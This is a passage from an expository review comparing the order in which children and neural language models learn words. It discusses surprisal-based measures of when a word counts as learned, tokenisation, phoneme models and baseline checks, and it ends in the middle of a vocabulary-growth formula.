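To compare a model with children, researchers need existing data on children for something that both learn step by step. The best-documented example is the order in which children begin to say common words. *Consistency and Variability in Children's Word Learning Across Languages* (Braginsky, Yurovsky and colleagues, 2019) pooled parents' reports on more than 32,000 children learning ten languages. It notes that children's first words are very similar, and that they refer to people ("mom"), routines ("hi", "uh-oh"), animals and foods. If a model trained only on text learned words in a similar order, the text might be enough to explain that order. Differences could point to what children get from other sources.

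### Deciding when a model has learned a word

Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen worked out ages of acquisition for language models in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*. They started from 651 words on the CDI, the parents' checklist, and kept the 611 that their models stored as single vocabulary items. They trained an LSTM and a GPT-2, which read from left to right, and a BERT and a bidirectional LSTM, which used the context on both sides of a missing word. All four trained on the same books and Wikipedia articles, about 852 million tokens, and went through them about five times.

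For each word, Chang and Bergen collected up to 512 places where it occurred in text held back from training. At about 200 points during training, they averaged the word's surprisal across these places for each model. These averages form a learning curve, which generally falls as the model gets better at predicting the word. They smoothed the curve by fitting an S-shape to it, then chose the point at which to count the word as learned.

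For children, that point is the age at which half of them say the word. Chang and Bergen used the halfway point between two surprisals: the one the model would have if it guessed at random, and the lowest it ever reached for that word. For the word "for" in the LSTM, random guessing gives 14.9 bits and the lowest value was 4.4 bits, so the cut-off is

$$\frac{14.9 + 4.4}{2} = 9.65 \text{ bits}.$$

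The model's age of acquisition for "for" is the training step at which the fitted curve crosses 9.65 bits. Chang and Bergen used the logarithm of that step in their analysis.

As probabilities, 14.9 bits is about 1 in 30,000, 4.4 bits is about 1 in 21 and the cut-off is about 1 in 800. The LSTM counts as having learned "for" when it assigns the word a probability of 1 in 800 in places where "for" is the right word. This is only loosely analogous to the criterion of half of all children, because half the distance in bits measures one learner's progress and not a share of a population. The cut-off also differs between words, and is easier to pass for words that the model still predicts badly at the end of training.

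The midpoint of the fitted curve does not give a usable learning time for the word "for". The curve starts at 156,753.5 bits, which puts its midpoint at $10^{-9.6}$ training steps, before the first step is over. The halfway rule is more robust. Chang and Bergen tried cut-offs at every other tenth of the distance, and nearly all the effects they found kept the same direction.

### What predicts the order

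Chang and Bergen then tested which properties of a word predict its age of acquisition in the models and in children. They measured word frequency and sentence length in the models' own training text for the models, and in 7.5 million tokens of North American CHILDES for children. The table shows how each property relates to learning after controlling for the others.

| Property of the word | Children | Left-to-right models | Two-way models |
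|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent | earlier | earlier | earlier |
| Occurs in longer sentences | later | later (GPT-2 only) | later |
| Has more letters | later | earlier | earlier |
| More concrete | earlier | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Word class | nouns first, function words last | nouns and function words after verbs and adjectives | no clear effect |
| Variance explained by all five | 43% | 92–93% | 94–95% |

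Word frequency alone explained 91 to 94% of the variance in when the models learned words, and about 1% of the variance in when children did. The first words that all the models learned included "a", "and", "of" and "the", and the last included "kitty", "popsicle" and "slipper". Children's first words included "mommy", "ball" and "bye". Children learned "if" late, although it is among the most frequent words in speech to them. "Yum" was among the first words for children and among the last for the models.

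Some of the models' dependence on frequency comes from Chang and Bergen's use of surprisal to measure learning, which made a strong link between frequency and learning likely from the start. They found that early in training, all four models mostly reproduce how common each word is, whatever the context. "For" makes up roughly one word in a hundred of ordinary English, so a model that knew only word frequencies would give it a surprisal of about 6.6 bits. That is well below the cut-off of 9.65, so the model would count as having learned "for" without knowing anything about where the word goes. "Lollipop" is so rare that its frequency alone gives a higher surprisal than random guessing, and the LSTM's surprisal for it rises at first. Later the models come close to the probabilities of word pairs, and only after that do they use wider context.

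The figure of 1% for children is misleading in the other direction. Frequent words tend to be abstract, like "the" and "if", and children find abstract words hard, so the effects of frequency and abstractness partly hide each other. *It's All in the Interaction* (Coffey, Zeitlin and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,461 American children aged 16 to 30 months and 671 words from the checklist. It found a correlation of −0.52 between a word's log frequency and its imageability, which is how easily adults can picture what it means.

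Coffey and colleagues analyzed word frequency and imageability (how easy a word is to picture) together and found that both strongly predicted whether a child would say a word. The odds were 2.3 times as high for a word one standard deviation more frequent than another, and 2.9 times as high for a word one standard deviation more imageable. Frequency also helped more with words that are easy to picture. Hearing a word like "the" many times may not teach a child what it means, but a child still has to hear an easily pictured word like "yurt" to learn it.

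Results from other large samples are similar. Braginsky and colleagues found that frequency was the strongest predictor overall in their ten languages, followed by concreteness. In *Predicting ages of acquisition for children's early vocabulary across 27 languages*, Tan, Loukatou and colleagues (2024) found that the roughly 84,000 children in their sample learned frequent and concrete words earlier. Children therefore depend on frequency, but much less exclusively than the models do. The fairest comparison is between the figures for all five properties together, which are 43% for children and 92 to 95% for models.

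Even this comparison makes children look more unpredictable than they are. The models' frequency counts come from the exact text they learned from. For children, the counts come from recordings of one set of families, and the ages of acquisition come from parents in another. Braginsky and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch limits how much variation any analysis of this kind can explain. Some of the gap between 43% and 95% is therefore measurement error, but it's hard to know how much.

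### Word length and concreteness

Children say short words earlier and the models learn them later, but this difference reveals little about learning. Children seem to say short words earlier mostly because they are easier to pronounce. Braginsky and colleagues found that the number of sounds in a word had a large effect on when children say it (a standardised coefficient of −0.31) and a small one on when they understand it (−0.07). The models don't pronounce words, and they process each of the 611 words as a single item, without its letters. Chang and Bergen suspect that the models learn short words later because short words tend to have more meanings, but their analysis did not include the number of meanings.

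Children learn concrete words early, but none of the four models did once the analysis took the other properties into account. Children may learn these words early because they can see and touch what the words refer to, or because parents use them in sentences where they are easy to predict. If predictability were the reason, a model that learns from sentences alone should also learn concrete words early. Chang and Bergen conclude that easier sentences cannot explain the effect in children.

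### What the training text does to the comparison

That conclusion would be stronger if the models had been trained on sentences that parents say. At 13,000 words a day, a child would need about 180 years to hear the 852 million words in the training text. The models' sentences averaged 15 tokens, compared with 4.5 in speech to children, and the frequencies of the checklist words in the two sources correlated at only 0.78. The models learn "kitty" and "yum" late partly because books and encyclopedias rarely use them. Chang and Bergen caution that the different texts confound any direct comparison of the first and last words that models and children learn.

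The analysis of word properties is safer, because it relates each learner's order to the frequencies in its own kind of input. A model trained on books still depends more on frequency than children do, even though the frequencies differ. The result for concreteness is less certain. Parents say things like "where's your shoe?" and "drink your milk", where a concrete noun follows a few familiar words, while in an encyclopedia the same noun could follow almost anything. Concreteness might therefore affect models trained on what parents say, even though it doesn't affect models trained on books. Chang and Bergen also treat their models as examples of successful learners from text, which show what one might expect from this kind of learning, and not as simulations of a child restricted to language.

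Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025) came closest to repeating Chang and Bergen's study on more suitable text, in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on three datasets that resemble children's input to varying degrees, and tracked a set of common words through training with nine measures, including Chang and Bergen's. None of the nine produced an order that correlated strongly with the order in which children learn the words. Many of them, including Chang and Bergen's, closely followed word frequency.

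The mismatch with children therefore doesn't come only from training on Wikipedia. However, Ficarra and colleagues also changed the rule for when a word counts as learned, to the point where its curve settles, because some of their curves did not move steadily in one direction. So comparing the two studies can't show how much of each difference between models and children, such as the one for concreteness, comes from the training text.

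### Using a model to measure what children hear

Researchers can use a language model to measure a property of the speech children hear, such as how predictable each word is from the words before it. They then check whether that property is related to when children learn the word. Unlike studies that use the model to simulate a child's learning, this approach doesn't need the model to learn like a child, as long as the measurement is good.

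Portelance, Degen and Frank (2020), in *Predicting Age of Acquisition in Early Word Learning Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, took the second approach, though they say their network is not meant as a cognitive model. They trained a small LSTM on 6.5 million words of speech from 39 collections, each recorded with one English-speaking child. After training, they calculated each word's average surprisal across its occurrences in the transcripts. This measure differs from a word's age of acquisition in a model, which depends on the course of training. Chang and Bergen found that a word's lowest surprisal and its age of acquisition in the same model were closely correlated (0.88 to 0.92), but mostly because both depend on frequency. Controlling for frequency reduced the correlation to between 0.22 and 0.46.

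Portelance and colleagues used surprisal and other properties to predict American children's ages of acquisition for 314 words. They predicted each word from an analysis of the other 313, so that no word contributed to its own prediction. The errors, averaged over all the words, were:

| Information used | Average error in months |
|---|---|
| The average age for all words | 2.35 |
| Surprisal | 2.12 |
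| Frequency | 2.00 |
| Surprisal and frequency | 2.00 |
| Frequency and five other properties | 1.92 |
| Surprisal, frequency and the five others | 1.88 |

Each analysis except the first also accounted for whether the word was a noun, a function word or a predicate (here, a verb, adjective or adverb). The five other properties were the number of sounds, concreteness, two ratings of emotional tone and how strongly adults associate the word with babies.

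Adding surprisal to the other predictors reduced the average error by 0.04 months, or about a day. The error fell by 0.22 months, or about a week, for function words and by 0.08 months for predicates, but rose very slightly for nouns. Of the 50 words whose predictions improved most, 17 were function words, 32 were predicates and one was a noun, although nouns made up 189 of the 314 words.

Portelance, Duan and colleagues (2023) found the same division in a larger study, *Predicting Age of Acquisition for Children's Early Vocabulary in Five Languages*. After controlling for frequency and concreteness, they found that children learned more predictable predicates and function words earlier, but predictability was not related to when they learned nouns. Surprisal from an LSTM generally predicted when children learned words better than surprisal from simple counts of short word sequences, so the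 network captured something about context that the counts missed.

Portelance, Duan and colleagues also compared languages, and found that children said the same predicate earlier in languages where it was more predictable. This is the best evidence for the approach, because a word and its translation mean roughly the same thing, so concreteness can't easily explain why children learn one before the other. A related analysis of seven languages, *Does surprisal affect word learning?*, also found that children learn predictable predicates earlier and that predictability makes no difference for nouns. In that analysis, taking surprisal into account also weakened the usual effects of frequency and concreteness.

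These results fit Gleitman's idea of syntactic bootstrapping but don't establish it, because surprisal is not a measure of grammar. A verb may have low surprisal because the structure of the sentence narrows down what could come next, or because it belongs to a phrase the child hears every day. Either could help a child learn the word, but only the first would be syntactic bootstrapping.

Children could also influence how their parents speak, since parents may use a word in more regular ways once they know their child understands it. The transcripts in the 2020 study include speech to children up to about age five, while the ages of acquisition come from children of 30 months or younger, so some of the speech is to children who already knew these words.

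### Surprisal against plain frequency

In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank tested the same idea on models trained on recordings from individual families. According to the abstract, the models' likelihoods for individual words correlate with children's learning of those words, but in the results, no analysis that used model likelihoods did better than one that used plain word frequency.

Feng, Tan and Frank calculated ages of acquisition from vocabulary checklists that the families in the project had filled in about every three months. They then compared two ways of predicting these ages. One used log frequency, concreteness and word class, and the other replaced log frequency with the word's average surprisal in a language model. They made the comparison with surprisals averaged over the single-family models, with surprisals from models trained on all the families together, and with surprisals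 from models trained on 24.5 million words of CHILDES. In all three cases, the analysis with frequency scored better on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

Frequent words have lower surprisal, with a correlation between −0.42 and −0.56, and children tend to learn frequent words earlier when the analysis controls for concreteness and word class. A model's likelihoods would therefore be related to children's learning even if they contained only a noisy record of frequency. Feng, Tan and Frank suggest something like this, but call their findings on children's vocabulary preliminary.

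This result is more consistent with the work of Portelance and colleagues than it might seem. Feng, Tan and Frank replaced frequency with surprisal. Portelance and colleagues had also found that this made predictions worse, with an error of 1.97 months for surprisal and the five other properties, compared with 1.92 for frequency and the same five. Surprisal helped only when Portelance and colleagues added it to frequency, which Feng, Tan and Frank did not try. Feng, Tan and Frank also scored all the words together, so a small gain for verbs and function words would be hard to see among the many nouns. Testing whether surprisal from these models carries any extra information would require adding it to frequency and reporting each word class separately.

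The results also depend on how researchers build these models. In *How does linguistic context influence word learning?*, Alhama, Rowland and Kidd (2023) trained models on speech to children, representing each word by the words around it. They found that children learn nouns and verbs later if these words share contexts with many other words, and that only the nearest surrounding words matter much, especially for nouns.

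Earlier researchers disagreed even on whether varied contexts help or hinder word learning. Hills and colleagues reported in 2010 that children learn words with more varied contexts earlier. In a separate study of five languages, Chang and Bergen used an equivalent measure and found that varied contexts delay learning. Alhama and colleagues think the answer depends heavily on how researchers define variety of context. Surprisal is better defined, but it also changes with the network, its size and its training text.

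### The early lead of nouns

Surprisal is least useful for nouns, which English-speaking children learn most quickly. Chang and Bergen found that their left-to-right models learned nouns later than verbs and adjectives of similar frequency. They infer that the way English nouns are used in text cannot explain why children learn them early. This agrees with Gentner's view that nouns are easier to match to what they refer to.

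The models may learn nouns late because nouns are hard to predict from the words before them. A left-to-right model given "look at the" must predict the next word from thousands of possible nouns. A two-way model can also use the words that follow, and in the two-way models the difference between nouns and verbs disappeared. But a noun that is hard to predict is not necessarily hard to understand. A child who sees a dog and hears "look at the dog" doesn't need to have guessed the last word. The models' difficulty with nouns is therefore weak evidence that nouns are hard to learn from text, though it does show that predictability gives nouns no advantage.

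Coffey and colleagues still found a noun lead in children after accounting for frequency, imageability and their interaction. The odds that a child would say a noun were nearly four times those for a comparable verb or adjective, which suggests that the lead isn't only due to nouns being easy to picture. But almost every noun on the checklist is easy to picture, with an average rating of 6.3 out of 7 compared with 4.0 for verbs and adjectives, so it's difficult to separate the effect of being a noun from the effect of being easy to picture.

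Zhou, Tarr and Yurovsky (2023), in *Quantifying the Roles of Visual, Linguistic, and Visual-Linguistic Complexity in Verb Acquisition*, tried to measure what makes verbs harder to learn than nouns. They used two large pretrained networks, one for images and one for text, to compare 210 nouns and 210 verbs from a collection of labelled photographs. Images of the same verb differed more from one another than images of the same noun, and images of different verbs were harder to tell apart than images of different nouns. In text, verbs were no more variable than nouns, but they were still harder to tell apart.

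Zhou and colleagues also checked whether words with similar images have similar representations in text, which could let a learner use one to find the other. With one image and one sentence for each word, the correct pairing of images and words fitted better than 75.6% of random pairings for nouns, but only 59.8% for verbs. When they averaged about eight images of each verb, verbs did nearly as well as nouns. The variability of a verb's images was the strongest predictor of when children learn it. These results support Gentner, but photographs do not show movement, which may make each verb look more varied, and different verbs more alike, than they do to a child watching someone walk or jump.

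Some studies report that children learning Korean (Choi and Gopnik, 1995) and Mandarin (Tardif and colleagues, 1999) learn verbs earlier than nouns, which Gentner's explanation also has to account for. Chang and Bergen note, however, that this result depends on the setting and on how vocabulary is measured. Coffey and colleagues accept that Chinese children learn more verbs, but describe the general shift from social words to nouns and then to verbs as remarkably stable across languages.

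Tan and colleagues studied 27 languages and dialects, including Korean, Cantonese and two varieties of Mandarin, and found that word properties had similar effects across all of them, with an average correlation of 0.85. This suggests that Korean and Mandarin children also learn concrete words early. It does not settle whether they learn nouns first, because Tan and colleagues studied what makes children learn one word before another within each language.

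Language models could help explain why children say verbs earlier, relative to nouns, in some languages than in others. Korean and Mandarin speakers often leave out nouns when it's clear what they are talking about, and a Korean verb comes at the end of its sentence. Children therefore hear more verbs on their own or in final position, and Braginsky and colleagues found that children learn words earlier if they often hear them in these ways. Researchers could train models of the same design on speech to children in English, Korean and Mandarin, and test whether verbs are easier to predict, relative to nouns, in the languages where children say them earlier. Portelance, Duan and colleagues found that children say a predicate earlier where it is more predictable, so predictability is a plausible explanation.

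Reading direction would also be a problem for this experiment. By the time a left-to-right model reaches the verb, it has seen the rest of the sentence in Korean but often only the subject in English. Word order would therefore give Korean verbs an advantage, whether or not their meanings were easier to learn. It's not clear that researchers should correct for this, since children also hear the sentence in that order. A two-way model would remove most of the advantage. If Korean verbs were easier only for the left-to-right model, word order would be the likely reason, but researchers would still have to show that it matters to children.

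## The kind of model and the measure of a learned word

A standard language model differs from a child in more than reading direction. The model starts with a ready-made list of written word pieces, while a child has to find words in a stream of sound. It also goes over the same text several times, stays the same size throughout training and never talks to anyone. Any of these differences, or the rule researchers use to decide that the model has learned a word, could make its order of learning words differ from a child's.

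### Word pieces

Before training a model, researchers run a program called a tokeniser, which builds the list of word pieces. It usually starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pieces that most often occur together. A rare word like "conundrum" may be split into "con", "und" and "rum", but common words like "milk" end up as single items, so the model has them as units before training begins.

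In *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025) tested models with lexical decision, a task in which people see a real word and an invented one and pick the real one. They used software to make a plausible non-word for each of 1,000 common and 1,000 rare English words, such as "monding" for "sending". A model passes when the real word has the lower surprisal. In some tests, only a space comes before the word or non-word. In others, it appears in a sentence where the real word fits, or in a random sentence where it doesn't.

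Both models in the table use Llama, a left-to-right design from Meta, and learned from the same 10 million words of BabyLM text. Each score is the percentage of pairs in which the model preferred the real word.

| Test | Word pieces | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Common words, no sentence | 83.6 | 99.0 |
| Rare words, no sentence | 68.6 | 93.3 |
| Common words, fitting sentence | 92.7 | 99.8 |
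| Rare words, fitting sentence | 81.1 | 94.7 |
| Common words, random sentence | 83.7 | 99.0 |
| Rare words, random sentence | 76.1 | 92.5 |

Putting the word in a fitting sentence helps the word-piece model most. The model can give "monding" a low probability because a different sort of word is likely at that point, even if it hasn't learned that "monding" isn't a word. This is why Bunzeck and Zarrieß think surprisal in context hides a weakness. A bigger network doesn't remove this weakness. A character model with half a million parameters scored 97.6% on common words without a sentence, while a word-piece model with a billion parameters, trained on far more text, scored 87.5%.

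The character models also learned words before grammar, as children do, whereas the word-piece models improved on both at once. Bunzeck and Zarrieß conclude that character models are a better choice for studying how children learn.

Bunzeck and Zarrieß averaged surprisal over a word's pieces, which may exaggerate the difference. One GPT-2 with word pieces chose the real word in only 35.6% of the pairs with common words, which is worse than guessing, but in 79.1% of those with rare words. Suppose that "sending" is one piece with a surprisal of 12 bits, and "monding" is two pieces, "mond" with 16 bits and "ing" with 4. The non-word then has the lower average, 10 bits, even though the model gives the whole of "sending" a probability 256 times as high. Rare words usually come in several pieces too, so averaging should hurt them less, which fits GPT-2's scores. It can't explain why the largest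 word-piece models did better on common words than on rare ones, and Bunzeck and Zarrieß leave the cause open. The character models avoid the problem because each non-word is as long as its real partner.

### Finding words in sound

Text split into characters, with spaces between the words, is still very different from what an infant hears. In *From Babble to Words*, Goriely, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2024) made text more like speech by splitting it into single characters, removing the spaces, and converting the spelling into phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. They trained the same GPT-2 design on 100 million words of BabyLM text with each of the eight combinations of these changes.

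With all three changes, the score on the BLiMP grammar tests fell from 77.8% to 72.5%. The score on a supplementary set fell further, from 69.4% to 57.6%, mostly because of tests that use punctuation to show who is speaking. A modern network therefore seems to lose only a few points when it learns grammar from an unbroken stream of phonemes, though the exact size of the loss is uncertain because each version was trained only once.

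Goriely and colleagues tested word knowledge with BabySLM, a benchmark that Marvin Lavechin and colleagues built for models that learn from phonemes or recordings. In one of its tests the model must prefer "temperature" to an invented word such as "tempfature". The GPT-2 trained on single phonemes without spaces scored 87.8%, compared with 71.2% when a tokeniser had merged the phonemes into larger pieces. According to Bunzeck and Zarrieß, Lavechin's own models did worse than the single-phoneme GPT-2 despite much more input, with 75.4% for a network trained on phonemes and 56.8% for one trained on recordings. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) reports a similar weakness beyond words, with models trained on speech still far behind text models in grammar and meaning.

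Most of the difficulty of real speech lies in getting from the recording to the phonemes, a step that phoneme models skip. Goriely and colleagues used software to convert spelling to phonemes in a single American accent, so their model never has to recognise a word in two different voices.

Language models trained on phonemes can learn to find words from little data. In *BabyLM's First Words*, Goriely and Buttery (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on CHILDES transcripts in 31 languages, converted to phonemes with no word boundaries. The next sound is fairly easy to predict inside a word, but many sounds could follow the end of one, so surprisal tends to jump where a new word starts. The probability the model gave to the utterance ending at a given point was an even better cue, since an utterance can only end where a word does. The models found boundaries in all 31 languages and improved very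 little beyond about 180,000 words of training text, which is two weeks of speech for a child who hears 13,000 words a day. Goriely and Buttery don't claim that their models simulate a child, but the result supports the idea that infants can find words from the statistics of sounds.

A model can learn where words begin and end without learning which words exist. Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026), in *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*, checked the BabySLM word pairs and found that the real word had the more typical sequence of English sounds in 70.3% of them. A model could therefore score about 70% by learning only which sounds tend to follow one another, without knowing any words. The 71.2% and 75.4% scores above are close to that figure, but the 87.8% score is much higher.

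Ku and Pierrehumbert then built 2,000 pairs in which the non-word had more typical sounds than the word. Their BERT models scored between 48% and 51% on these pairs after training on 10 million words. After 100 million words, the phoneme models fell to between 40% and 44%, so they relied more on typical sounds when trained on more data. All of these models used merged pieces, and a single-phoneme model may not fail in the same way.

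Ku and Pierrehumbert added up the scores of a word's pieces, whereas Bunzeck and Zarrieß averaged them. On Ku and Pierrehumbert's ordinary pairs, the real word scored higher 93 to 99% of the time when it was stored as one piece, and 77 to 82% of the time when it was stored in several. This is the reverse of the GPT-2 result on common and rare words, which strengthens the suspicion that averaging caused the GPT-2 result, although the two teams also used different kinds of model.

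Ku and Pierrehumbert were mainly interested in intonation, which transcripts leave out. They estimated it from the text and inserted markers for the breaks between phrases and for a rising or falling tone at the end of a sentence. They then tested whether a model's representation of a word like "cow" was closer to another animal or to "milk", which the networks trained on one boy's transcripts had grouped it with. Guessing would score 50%. After 10 million words of training, the model with intonation chose the word of the same kind 60.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for a model trained on ordinary spelling. Each model was trained only once and there were 300 test items, so the difference could be partly chance. The spelling model was also better at sorting words into six categories after the same amount of training.

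Frermann and Frank (2017), in *Prosodic Features from Large Corpora of Child-Directed Speech*, used recordings of mothers talking to 22 children. They measured 88 properties of the pitch, loudness and rhythm of each word, and used them to predict when children learn each of 600 words from the CDI parent checklist. Adding these properties to word frequency improved predictions for words held back from the analysis. However, the same measurements separated nouns from function words, and the analysis did not control for word class. Some of the gain may therefore come from the kinds of words mothers stress rather than from the stress itself.

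### Repetition, size and growing up

Experiments give only indirect evidence of how repeated passes over the same text affect word learning. Ficarra and colleagues found that their GPT-2 models began to overfit when trained for a long time on CHILDES or BabyLM text, meaning they kept improving on the training text while getting worse on new text. They stopped training the CHILDES models after 2,600 to 2,800 steps, but trained on a mixture of 600 million words for 30,000 steps, or 12 passes. Bunzeck and Zarrieß cite a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues in which models learned frequent words stably but lost rare ones as training continued. The order in which a model learns rare words may therefore depend on when the researchers stop training.

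A direct test would compare ten passes over 10 million words with one pass over 100 million words of the same kind of speech. If the two models learned words in different orders, repetition would be at least part of the reason, though the larger text would also be more varied.

Researchers can limit overfitting by shrinking the network. Goriely and Buttery used 400,000 parameters for their smallest samples, of about 20,000 words, and 19 million for five million words of English. The dialogue model of Padovani and colleagues had 135 million parameters for 10 million words, more than 13 per word. But a small network can also perform worse. When Bunzeck and Zarrieß enlarged their character model from half a million to 22 million parameters, its score on rare words presented without a sentence rose from 83.0% to 93.3%.

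A child's memory and control over speech develop while the child is learning words, and Ficarra and colleagues suggest that this affects which words come first. A network doesn't mature in this way, whatever its size. Children at first say only one or two words at a time, which may favour "milk" over "the", while a model can produce any word in its vocabulary from the start. Some of the difference between models and children could therefore reflect what children can say rather than what they know. Researchers could check this by comparing models with checklists of the words infants *understand*.

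### Conversation

Many small models, including BabyBERTa, learn from individual sentences without the surrounding conversation. Padovani and colleagues instead trained theirs on three consecutive turns of conversation at a time. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward, to try to teach it to communicate. In one method, they gave the model 18,000 pairs of replies to a parent, each containing a child's real reply and a random one, and trained it to prefer the real one. In the other, the model wrote its own replies and received a score for each, based for example on how many words the reply shared with one by a larger language model.

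Training on real replies raised the model's score on new pairs of the same kind from 64.3% to 68.4%. Replacing the child's replies with ones written by the larger model raised it only to 64.9%, and rewarding the model's own replies lowered the score. None of the methods helped with grammar or word knowledge. BLiMP scores stayed between 55% and 57%, and scores on Bunzeck and Zarrieß's word test stayed around 40%, below chance.

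Padovani and colleagues also describe a more encouraging experiment by Ma and colleagues (2025), in which a GPT-2 that practised with a more fully trained teacher model learned words better than one trained in the ordinary way. But both studies replaced the parent with another language model and used a number as the reward, whereas a child who says "milk" may get milk. These experiments show that a little artificial feedback doesn't fix a model's grammar, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how much children gain from being understood.

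### What counts as knowing a word

The measure of a learned word also causes problems. Bunzeck and Zarrieß object that surprisal is nearly the same quantity that training reduces, so it tests a model on the task it was trained to do. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026) still applies a surprisal cut-off to models that see the scene before and after an action.

Ficarra and colleagues raise a different objection, that Chang and Bergen measured a word's surprisal only in places where the word occurs. A model that gave "water" a probability of one half everywhere would do very well on this measure, even though it would give the word the same probability in "put on your water" as in "a drink of water". Ficarra and colleagues therefore also measured surprisal in places where a word does not occur, where it should rise with training, and in both kinds of place together.

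Low probability in the wrong places isn't the whole answer either, because some wrong places are worse than others. So they compared the small model with Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger one, and measured the average gap:

$$\text{gap}(w) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \left|\log_2 q(w \mid c_m) - \log_2 r(w \mid c_m)\right|,$$

where $q$ is the small model, $r$ the large one and $c_1, \dots, c_M$ the contexts. Suppose that after "a drink of" the small model gives "water" a probability of 1/16 and the large one gives it 1/8. The gap is 1 bit. After "put on your" the small model might give it 1/1,024 and the large one 1/65,536, a gap of 6 bits. By this measure the small model knows fairly well where "water" goes, but not where it doesn't. The remaining measures weight each context by how strongly the small model itself expects the word there. Three kinds of score and three sets of contexts make nine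 measures.

For every measure, Ficarra and colleagues counted a word as learned at the first step after which its curve stayed within a narrow band (0.07) for the rest of training. The table shows the results for two words in a model trained on the 600-million-word mixture, where 0 is the start of training and 1 is the end.

| Measure | Contexts | "water" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | where the word occurs | 0.69 | 0.45 |
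| Surprisal | where it does not | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Gap from the large model | where the word occurs | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Gap from the large model | where it does not | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Weighted by the model's expectations | where the word occurs | never settled | 0.49 |
| Weighted by the model's expectations | where it does not | never settled | 0.89 |

Children say "water" at about 20 months and "the" at about 28. The model learns "the" first if the test uses places where the words belong, and "water" first if the test uses places where they don't. The second order matches the children's for these two words, but across the whole vocabulary, no measure gave an order that correlated with theirs at more than 0.31.

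Unlike a cut-off, the settling rule counts a word as learned even if its curve stops moving at a bad value, so a word the model has failed to learn can look like one it has mastered. The training schedule may also affect when words count as learned. Ficarra and colleagues used a linear schedule, which usually shrinks the adjustments to the network steadily towards zero, so curves will settle late in training partly because the network has nearly stopped changing. That may be why surprisal in the wrong contexts gave almost every word in their sample an age of about 0.9.

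It's also unclear what the less familiar measures capture. The five word properties from Chang and Bergen's analysis explained 62% of the variation in learning times when learning was measured by ordinary surprisal, but only 8% for surprisal in the wrong contexts and 3% for the gap in the wrong contexts. Ficarra and colleagues suggest that measures with little connection to frequency may hold more interesting information, but these measures may also be mostly noise. One could test this by checking whether models trained from different random starting points agree on the learning times, since noise wouldn't repeat.

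These models also learned concrete words later than abstract ones, the opposite of children, even when trained on CHILDES. This result weakens the idea that models would learn concrete words early if they were trained on what parents say. But Ficarra and colleagues tested every model on passages from the BabyLM mixture, so the CHILDES models had to predict words in subtitles, fiction and simplified encyclopedia articles.

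Bunzeck and Zarrieß describe a simpler way to detect misuse, proposed by Shafiabadi and Wisniewski (2025), who track surprisal in correct contexts and "anti-surprisal" in incorrect ones. They found that anti-surprisal rises and falls during training, so a model can learn a word's proper uses and still go through periods of misusing it. Children similarly call a horse "dog", but a parent filling in a checklist would still tick "dog". The one-sided measure that Ficarra and colleagues criticise may therefore be the closest match to checklist data, and matching the two-sided measures would require records of children's mistakes.

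### Simple baselines and other checks

A test can also be too easy. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues examined grammar tests built from sentence templates. In BLiMP's tests of subject-verb agreement, the verb always agrees with the first noun in the sentence, so a model can pass by matching the verb to that noun without knowing any other grammar.

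They trained BabyBERTa and two counting models on AO-CHILDES. One was a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the four words before it, and the other was a version that counts parts of speech. At least one of the counting models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 tests and on about a third of BLiMP's 67. BabyBERTa still had the higher average on Zorro, 78.9% against 63.4% for word counts and 57.6% for parts of speech, so it had learned something the counting models had not. But a high score on a test that a counting model can also pass is poor evidence that a model has learned more than counts.

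The same goes for words. A ranking by frequency and a table of common sound sequences are cheap to make, and both have already matched more elaborate models. Before crediting parents' speech with some difference in what a model learns, a researcher would need to do at least the following:

1. Train the same design on equal amounts of each kind of text, several times from different random starting weights. Ku and Pierrehumbert enlarged the network along with the text, so they can't separate the effects of the two.
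2. Use the same word pieces for every text, or single characters. A tokeniser built from CHILDES may store "kitty" whole where one built from Wikipedia splits it, and the resulting difference would look like an effect of the input.
3. Choose test words and sentences that are about equally familiar from every training text.
4. Run the counting models on the same test, and invert the test where possible, as Ku and Pierrehumbert did with sound patterns.
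5. Use more than one measure of word knowledge, and report how many words each one leaves out. When Padovani and colleagues looked into their scores on the BabyLM challenge's age-of-acquisition test, which had come out as either zero or close to −80, they found that each rested on between one and five words.

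## The speed of vocabulary growth and learning from a few examples

How fast a learner seems to pick up words also depends on the choice of measure. Frank compared children's vocabulary growth, which usually speeds up in the second year, with that of language models trained on speech to children. He concluded that children learn more from each word they hear as they grow older, but that the models do not improve in this way as they train.

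### Words as buckets

Frank starts from a simple picture of vocabulary growth that psychologists call an *accumulator model*. Each word has a bucket, and a drop falls into it every time a child hears the word. When the bucket is full, the child has learned the word. Harder words have bigger buckets.

An accumulator model can produce a spurt in vocabulary without any change in the child. Suppose a child hears each of ten words ten times a month. The child must hear one of the words 100 times to learn it, three of them 200 times and six of them 300 times. The child then learns one word at 10 months, three at 20 months and six at 30 months. Growth speeds up only because there are more hard words than easy ones. Bob McMurray used such a model in 2007 to argue that the vocabulary spurt needs no special explanation.

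To find out whether children also get better at learning, researchers need a model in which the drops can change size. Kachergis, Marchman and Frank (2022), in *Toward a “Standard Model” of Early Language Learning*, linked accumulators to the statistics of exams, in which a person's ability and a question's difficulty together determine the chance of a right answer. In Frank's version, the question is whether child $i$ says word $j$:

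$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}.$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the difficulty of the word and $\theta_i$ is the ability of the child, which grows with age $t$:

$$\theta_i(t) = \xi_i + \kappa_i \log\frac{t}{a_0} + \log H.$$

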